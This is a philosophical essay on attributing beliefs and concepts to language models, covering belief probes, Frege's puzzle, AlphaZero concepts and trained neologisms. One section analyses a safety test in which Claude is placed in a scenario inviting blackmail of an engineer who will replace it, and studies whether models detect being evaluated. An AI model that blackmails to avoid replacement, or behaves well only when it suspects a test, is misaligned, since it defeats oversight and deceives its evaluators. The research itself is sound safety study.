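Timothy Williamson proposed that interpreters should maximise a subject's knowledge rather than the number of true beliefs. Suppose Alex sees Bea across a room and decides, on the basis of a silly theory about faces, that she is a surgeon who sails and speaks Welsh. None of this is true of Bea, but all of it is true of Ceres, whom Alex has never met. An interpreter who tried only to make Alex's beliefs true would have to say that they were about Ceres, even though they would then be lucky guesses rather than knowledge. Alex knows some things about Bea, such as where she is, so Williamson's rule gives the sensible result that the beliefs are about her.

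In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever adapt the rule for machines by maximising the *interpreter's* knowledge. They use it to choose between readings of SmartCredit's output without requiring SmartCredit itself to know anything. The change is sensible for a credit score, but the rule can't work alone. When an agreeable chatbot outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", people could learn a lot by reading the sentence as a report of what the user believes, but it obviously doesn't mean that. The rule is therefore best used to choose among readings that the history of the words already allows.

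Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that models such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and knowledge of their own. They start from what any user can observe, that a chatbot understands and answers questions, and then rely on the connections between mental states. Someone who answers correctly normally knows the answer. Answering is an action, actions normally come from intentions, and anyone with an intention has the goal of carrying it out. By following enough of these connections, they reach the Whole Hog Thesis, that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

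Cappelen and Dever treat behaviour only as evidence of a mind, though their argument can look like functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having states with the right causal roles. Opponents of functionalism imagine systems whose states have all the right roles but which have no mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that such cases don't affect an argument from evidence. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have strong evidence that he is the murderer, and the bare possibility that he isn't gives us no reason to doubt that he is.

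They also describe Adam, who accepts that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. Adam can't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right, and he has no good reason to consult it about geography again. This is a strong argument for attributing some kind of knowledge to Claude, at least about capitals.

Cappelen and Dever's case is weaker when it relies on people's ability to recognise minds. People developed this ability by dealing with each other and with animals, whose behaviour didn't come from training on the writings of other creatures with minds. Finding out how a language model learned to write is like seeing Jones with a knife and then finding out that he is an actor on a film set. He might still be a murderer, but the knife is no longer much evidence of it. Cappelen and Dever would ask what a mind needs that such training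 fails to provide. Critics must answer this to show that models have no beliefs, but they can say without answering it that fluent text is weaker evidence of belief in a model than in a person.

As evidence that Claude has several goals, Cappelen and Dever report asking it what it wants. It said it wanted to understand, to be helpful within ethical bounds and to correct its mistakes. Developers train Claude to present itself in much this way, so it would probably give the same list whether or not the list was accurate. An interpreter would learn more by putting obstacles in Claude's way and seeing whether it found other ways to reach the same result.

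Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a network would help. Suppose a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle. That wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina. The example is a good objection to labels based on what a pattern looks like to a researcher, but it doesn't apply to the experiment in which replacing Texas features with California ones changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", because that label predicted what the model would do.

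### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside language models because the usual ways of measuring beliefs from behaviour don't suit them. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting the person choose which one pays them a dollar if it happens. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also wrote, in 2024, that a model's behaviour was limited to producing text. Models that use tools and carry out long tasks now give interpreters more behaviour to study, but the problem with rewards remains.

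"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" looks for an internal representation of truth, a way for a model to mark a sentence as true or false and use that mark to produce its output. The better such a representation meets four criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), the more it resembles a belief. Earlier probes failed largely because researchers relied on one criterion at a time.

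**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences from false ones, and the probes did well on new sentences of the same kind. But none of these sentences were negated, as in "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently found something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Researchers can easily add negations to a test, but it is harder to rule out that a probe is tracking a property such as being accepted by scientists instead of truth, because they can test accuracy only on settled questions.

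**Coherence** requires the marks on different sentences to fit together. If the representation gives probabilities, they should satisfy rules such as

$$P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$$

A probe is incoherent if it gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in France", because the two scores should add up to 1. Coherence also requires the scores to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. Burns and colleagues used coherence to train a probe without labels for which sentences were true. This lets researchers include questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. However, Herrmann and Levinstein found that this probe was also unreliable on negated sentences. They think this is because too many properties other than truth are coherent, including being believed by most Westerners.

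**Uniformity** requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on plants. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They also found that probes worked better at later layers for logically more complex sentences. A model might therefore track truth in a way that no single direction captures. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, and say they require uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier to measure.

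**Use** requires the representation to guide what the model does, as beliefs do. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by asking a model whether statements were true, changing the activations that seemed to mark them as true or false, and checking whether its answers got worse. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest going beyond questions about truth. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If an interpreter changes the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend something else, such as holding a newspaper overhead. This prediction assumes that the model's goal is to help. A model whose goal was to get the person wet would need the same belief about umbrellas to give bad advice, so an interpreter can't test for beliefs without some idea of the model's goals.

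### Frege's puzzle

Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. If Superman is in the room, then Clark Kent is too. But a report of what Lois believes can go from true to false when one name replaces the other. Frege explained this by saying that words in a report of someone's belief stand for their senses, not for the things they usually refer to.

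A log of a model's attitudes would have to describe things as the model represents them. Suppose a bank's model is about to reject applicant 4471 while a customer is telling the same model about her sister Lucie. Lucie is applicant 4471, but nothing in the conversation reveals this. The log entry "Goal: reject the customer's sister" would pick out the right person but be badly misleading, because the model does not represent the applicant as the customer's sister.

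Kripke gave a two-language version of the puzzle. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city called Londres and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty", never realising that the two names refer to the same city. An interpreter has equally good evidence for saying that Pierre believes London is pretty and for saying that he doesn't.

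GPT-J raises similar difficulties. After researchers edited it to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers reports this as a sign that the edit had not changed a robust representation of the fact. The result is not decisive, because the name of another tower in Rome could also be a correct answer. People, too, sometimes recall a fact more easily in one direction than the other. Frege's puzzle suggests a better test, which is to ask the edited model where to find the iron tower built for the Paris exhibition of 1889. If it answers "Paris" to this but "Rome" when the question names the tower, an interpreter who attributes to it a belief about the tower should also specify how it represents the tower.

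Chalmers also notes that the method seemed to respond to words rather than concepts, since it treated "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Later models seem less like Pierre in this respect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude as in a smaller model. Shared concepts make shared beliefs more likely but don't guarantee them, since Pierre has the concept of a city in both languages and still fails to connect his two beliefs. Shared concepts also don't ensure that a model can use a fact in both directions. An interpreter who has edited a fact in a model should therefore test the edit in reverse, under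 other descriptions and in other languages, before reporting that the model's belief has changed.

### Did Claude Opus 4.6 believe it was in a test?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation might be a test. But an NLA's description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that NLAs can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated.

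If they are right, the finding matters in practice, because a model that recognises tests might behave better in them than with real users. Nobody can check directly what Claude believed, so the researchers made changes that should affect such a belief and looked for matching changes in the NLA's descriptions.

To measure Claude's awareness of being tested, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from its side of each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They marked a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model 97 per cent of the time.

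They first compared tests with ordinary use. Of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, the measure marked two as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, it marked more than 5 per cent of the transcripts as aware. In seven of those ten, Claude did not mention a test in any transcript.

To steer Claude, they then subtracted its activations for a control prompt from its activations for a matching prompt stating that it was being tested. Adding this difference to Claude's activations during six evaluations raised the measure on all six, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six.

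Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measure fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the measure as an estimate of how strongly Claude believed anything. The rule that one description out of 50 is enough can make a rare kind of description look common. If each description has a chance $q$ of mentioning a test, and the descriptions are independent, the chance of marking a transcript as aware is

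$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

The chance that at least one of 50 descriptions mentions a test is about 5 per cent if one description in a thousand does so, and about 39 per cent if one in a hundred does. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected. Most of the 50 tokens came from other parts of very long answers, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

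Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of Claude differs between tests and ordinary use. They deny that the experiments show that this state is a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts or the format of benchmark questions would have changed in the same way. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic can't settle which interpretation is right, since it made them less artificial and less like tests at the same time. Comparing evaluations with ordinary use has the same weakness.

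The steering experiment is somewhat better evidence of belief. The evaluation prompts stayed the same, and the added vector came from a statement about testing. But adding a vector that carries information about testing could make an NLA produce text about tests regardless of what Claude's state represented before.

Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness also fit the rival interpretation well. One was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of difficult science questions). A student practicing on old exam papers at home knows the questions are exam-style but doesn't believe she is sitting an exam. Claude might likewise represent a question as GPQA-style without representing its situation as a test, just as Lois represents Clark Kent without representing him as Superman.

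The evidence so far supports attributing to Claude an unspoken state that responds to the difference between tests and ordinary use. Further experiments are needed to support calling that state a belief.

### Experiments that would separate the two readings

The most useful experiment would vary how artificial a prompt looks independently of whether Claude has reason to think it is a test.

| Prompt | If the state is a belief about being tested | If the state tracks artificial prompts |
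|---|---|---|
| A student revising for an exam pastes in a multiple-choice question, in a conversation that is clearly real | Low | High |
| A natural-sounding request, after Claude has read a believable notice that its next task is a test | High | Low |

The second prompt needs another control, because the word "test" in the notice could by itself affect the NLA's descriptions. Researchers could use the same notice but say that the next task is for a different model.

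1. **Split the clue in two.** One document says that all requests from a certain account this week belong to an audit, and another, much later, shows that the current request came from that account. Neither looks artificial. A belief about being tested should appear only when Claude has both pieces of information and connects them.
2. **Use negation and other people's tests.** A user might credibly explain that yesterday's conversation was a test and today's is not, or ask for help in testing someone else's model. The words for testing are present in both cases, so a state that is active in both is probably tracking the topic. The two programming transcripts that the measure marked as aware suggest that this does happen.
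3. **Edit the description.** Šekrst and Geld recommend changing the part of a description that says what a state does and checking whether the rebuilt activation changes. Here, researchers would replace "I am being tested" with "this looks like a benchmark question". If the activation hardly changes, the reconstruction score gives no support to the first description over the second. If it does change, they can steer Claude with the difference and see whether it behaves as it does after reliable news of a test.
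4. **Look for an effect that depends on a goal.** If Claude believes that it is in a test and wants to appear safe, it should become more careful where safety is at stake and not when it is naming an organic compound. Steering the state should produce this pattern across many tasks. If steering has the same effect everywhere, or none, there is less reason to call the state a belief.
5. **Ask Claude afterwards.** Researchers could ask whether the conversation had been an evaluation and compare the answer with the NLA's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might lead Claude to put together clues that it hadn't connected before, and that a deceptive model might not answer honestly. Agreement between the two would therefore be only modest support for the claim about belief.

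## Describing states for which there is no human word

A model might sort its inputs in ways that nobody has needed a word for. In the most extreme case, human language could describe hardly anything inside the model. So an interpreter who labels a state "Texas" or "aware of a test" is assuming that English has suitable words for it.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

A conceptual scheme is a way of organising experience. Some philosophers have held that different cultures or periods have such different schemes that a truth in one can't be stated in another. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense. People share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages, so a radically different scheme would need a language we couldn't translate.

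Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a language that is true but untranslatable. He considered two things that might make it a language, which were that it organises the world or that it fits the evidence. Organising a wardrobe means arranging the shirts and shoes in it, and if a language organises things we recognise, we can begin to translate it. To fit all the evidence is just to be true, and we understand truth in another language through translation, as when we say that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, no one could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts were radically different from their own.

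Davidson didn't think partial failures of translation showed that speakers have different conceptual schemes (*Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, 2011). An interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, so she may be unable to tell whether someone who calls emeralds "blue" has an unusual concept or an unusual belief. But he accepted that translation can break down locally, and that we can describe the breakdown because we can translate so much else.

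Someone interpreting a language model can usually make sense of some features, such as those for Texas and rabbits, and compare an unfamiliar state with them. She can also find out that a state carries information and affects behaviour before she can translate it, which is a kind of evidence Davidson didn't consider. Such evidence would show that there is something to interpret, but not that its content is impossible to express.

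### Three ways to lack a word

Some concepts are easy to define but have no name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to produce answers that Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than it assigned to a reference answer. English has no word for such answers, and readers can't recognise them just by reading them.

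Other concepts mix properties that we keep apart. Rane and colleagues describe young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and then believe the tall glass contains more. If an interpreter translates the child's "more" as "a greater volume", the child is wrong about the glasses. Translating it as "taller" makes the child right, but that reading would be strange when the child asks for more juice. Neither English expression matches the child's concept.

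There may also be concepts that people can learn only through practice. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes one of AlphaZero's concepts as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. A player could memorise this description and still not know which move to make.

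### Paraphrase

The obvious way to describe an unfamiliar state is to paraphrase it in existing words. Anyone can read, dispute and test a paraphrase. Paraphrase works well for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability, but it would be clumsy for the child's "more". A paraphrase can also be wrong, as many descriptions from natural language autoencoders are.

An accurate definition can fail to convey an ability. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models three worked examples of the logical operation XOR and asked them to complete another. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt improved accuracy substantially more than adding a definition. With XNOR, which gives the opposite outputs and has a much rarer name, neither the name nor a definition helped. Berthon and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the procedure along with the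 word "XOR" from the many texts that use it. If so, replacing a word with a paraphrase that has the same meaning can lose much of what a model can do with the word.

### What four grandmasters learned from examples

An interpreter can also teach a concept by showing cases of it. Schut and colleagues did this with chess puzzles. To find concepts, they took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one rated 75 points above the other, preferred different moves. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same search. If $z_t^+$ is the activation $t$ moves into the preferred line and $z_t^-$ is the activation at the same point in a worse one, they looked for a direction $v$ that solves

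$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

The condition requires the direction to be at least as active throughout the preferred line, up to its last move $T$. Minimising $\|v\|_1$ keeps most of the numbers in $v$ at zero.

To test whether each direction could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the direction only if this version then played better in other positions of the same kind, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. To find concepts that might be new to people, they also discarded any direction they could reconstruct at least as well from activations on human games as from those on AlphaZero's own games.

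Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then took part in the study. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
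|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated to e3. That weakness would make a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster had matched AlphaZero on none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but matched it on two of the four new ones. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first test and missed it in the last.

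All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Three had only 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16, and their gains ranged from one to five puzzles. The new puzzles may also have been easier. No control group looked at AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have picked up its general style rather than particular concepts. Since nobody tried to teach the concepts in words, the study doesn't show that practice was the only way to learn them.

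Examples let a learner pick up a concept without forcing it into existing vocabulary. But any short list of examples fits several concepts, just as 20 photographs fitted both wolves and snow. A grandmaster who has learned the right concept also can't easily explain it to a colleague without showing them the puzzles.

### Training a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for machine concepts that have no human name. They accept that a long enough paraphrase may exist for any concept. But people without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". A new word also reminds researchers to check whether a machine's concept matches a familiar human one. If they call a neuron's concept "sentiment", they will tend to expect it to behave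 like the human concept.

To train a word, they add a token to a model's vocabulary and use it in ordinary English prompts. Each prompt $x$ comes with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Training adjusts only $e_w$, the list of numbers with which the network first represents the new word $w$:

$$\min_{e_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answers. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before on prompts that don't contain the word.

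Such a word can convey a human concept to a model. In one test, the researchers asked a Gemma model in plain English to ensure that its answers were a certain length, and none complied. Many more did when a trained word replaced "ensure". Such a word can also convey a model's concept to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused because it said the recipe might be hazardous. The word had not been trained in combination with "not", so the model could combine it with ordinary English. The effect on the scores was small, however, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

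In the follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers. On average, the words moved Gemma's answers 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. A word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability succeeded 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for putting five examples in the prompt. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a related method that trains a word on definitions instead of examples of the behaviour.

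A trained word is short and reusable, but its numbers work only in the model that developers trained it for. Like a sparse autoencoder feature, it may not correspond to a natural unit of the model's processing. It stands for whatever the preferred answers had in common, so different examples might have produced a different concept.

### Leaving a state undescribed

The interpreter can also predict a state's effects without describing the state. For example, an engineer could raise the 13,483 that Lucie asked about, run SmartCredit again and record the change in the score. If adding 1,000 lowers most applicants' scores by about 20 points, the bank can use this to predict and adjust scores without inventing a meaning for the number.

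Listing only the number's effects avoids false descriptions, but it gives Lucie nothing to dispute. If the number stood for her late payments, she could show that the records were wrong. The list also gives the bank little idea of when the pattern will stop holding. An engineer who knew that the number tracked late payments would expect trouble if the bank changed its payment dates.

### Replacing "belief"

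When an existing word doesn't quite fit, one option is conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts to make them more useful. In 2006, for example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Chalmers suggests that interpreters may need to revise "belief" and "desire" in a similar way. Following Patricia and Paul Churchland, he regards them as crude terms from everyday psychology.

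One revision would broaden what a belief-like state can be about. A bee may represent its surroundings in a form more like a map than a sentence, and Chalmers would count the bee's endorsement of that map as a generalised propositional attitude. Eric Schwitzgebel has introduced another revision, "belief\*", a version of belief that avoids questions about consciousness.

The state of Claude that differs between tests and ordinary use might meet only some of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief. Researchers could define a revised term for it instead of arguing about whether it is really a belief. The term could cover any state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use and affects behaviour, even if the state isn't consistent under negation.

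Researchers who use the new term risk answering an easier question than the one people asked. Safety researchers want to know whether Claude believes it is being tested because such a belief would combine with its goals and other information to produce new behaviour. A state that met only the weaker definition might not do that, so researchers who adopt the term should say which predictions they are giving up.

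### Words that work without anyone understanding them

Unlike a revised term, a trained word comes with only a list of numbers, not a definition that people can discuss. People may be able to use the word to control a model without understanding what it means. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim themselves point out that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

In the follow-up, the researchers trained a word to make Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack". An English speaker would not guess that a "lack answer" is a short one, but asking for one cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such expressions machine-only synonyms.

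One way to test a model's description of a trained word is to put the description into a prompt in place of the word and measure whether the behaviour follows. This is a good test of whether the description works on a model, but not of whether a person would learn the right concept from it. For a word trained on incorrect answers, a summary of Gemma's descriptions recommended random strings of characters, misspellings and truncated replies. The summary made Gemma's answers score as even more incorrect than the training examples, but a person who read it would think the word meant gibberish.

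Some uses of trained words don't require anyone to understand them. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) adapt a method in which developers train a model on harmful examples under a prompt that asks for harmful behaviour. The model then tends to behave that way only when a prompt asks for it, but any user can type such a prompt. Africa and Holmes replace the English prompt with a trained word and delete the word before release, so users can't use it. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, one model gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when someone typed the English label. With the new method, the figure was 0.1 per cent. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment.

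### Testing whether people understand a new word

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest testing people's understanding of a machine's concept by having them predict whether it applies to new cases. For example, a researcher could test someone on the word for answers to which Gemini assigns higher probability by showing them pairs of answers and asking which one the word fits better. Gemini's probabilities would determine the correct choice. Some pairs should contain answers of equal length, so that the person can't succeed just by choosing the shorter one.

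Africa and Holmes train their words on several kinds of question that would also make good tests for people. One is which of several changes would make the word stop applying. Someone who has noticed only that "good" answers are effusive may recognise typical cases but choose the wrong change when Gemma gives an effusive answer a low score. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) uses a similar idea with images, having people and models rate whether an invented name applies. A researcher could alter an example in small steps and see whether a person and a model stop applying a new word at the same point.

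Some concepts may have no recorded correct answers to compare with. In those cases, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring whether people improve at a task, such as by tracking a chess player's rating. This needs a comparison group, since almost any extra training might help. When Schut and colleagues taught concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero, they also trained some versions on random positions from its games, and those versions improved much less. A larger study of grandmasters could make the same comparison.
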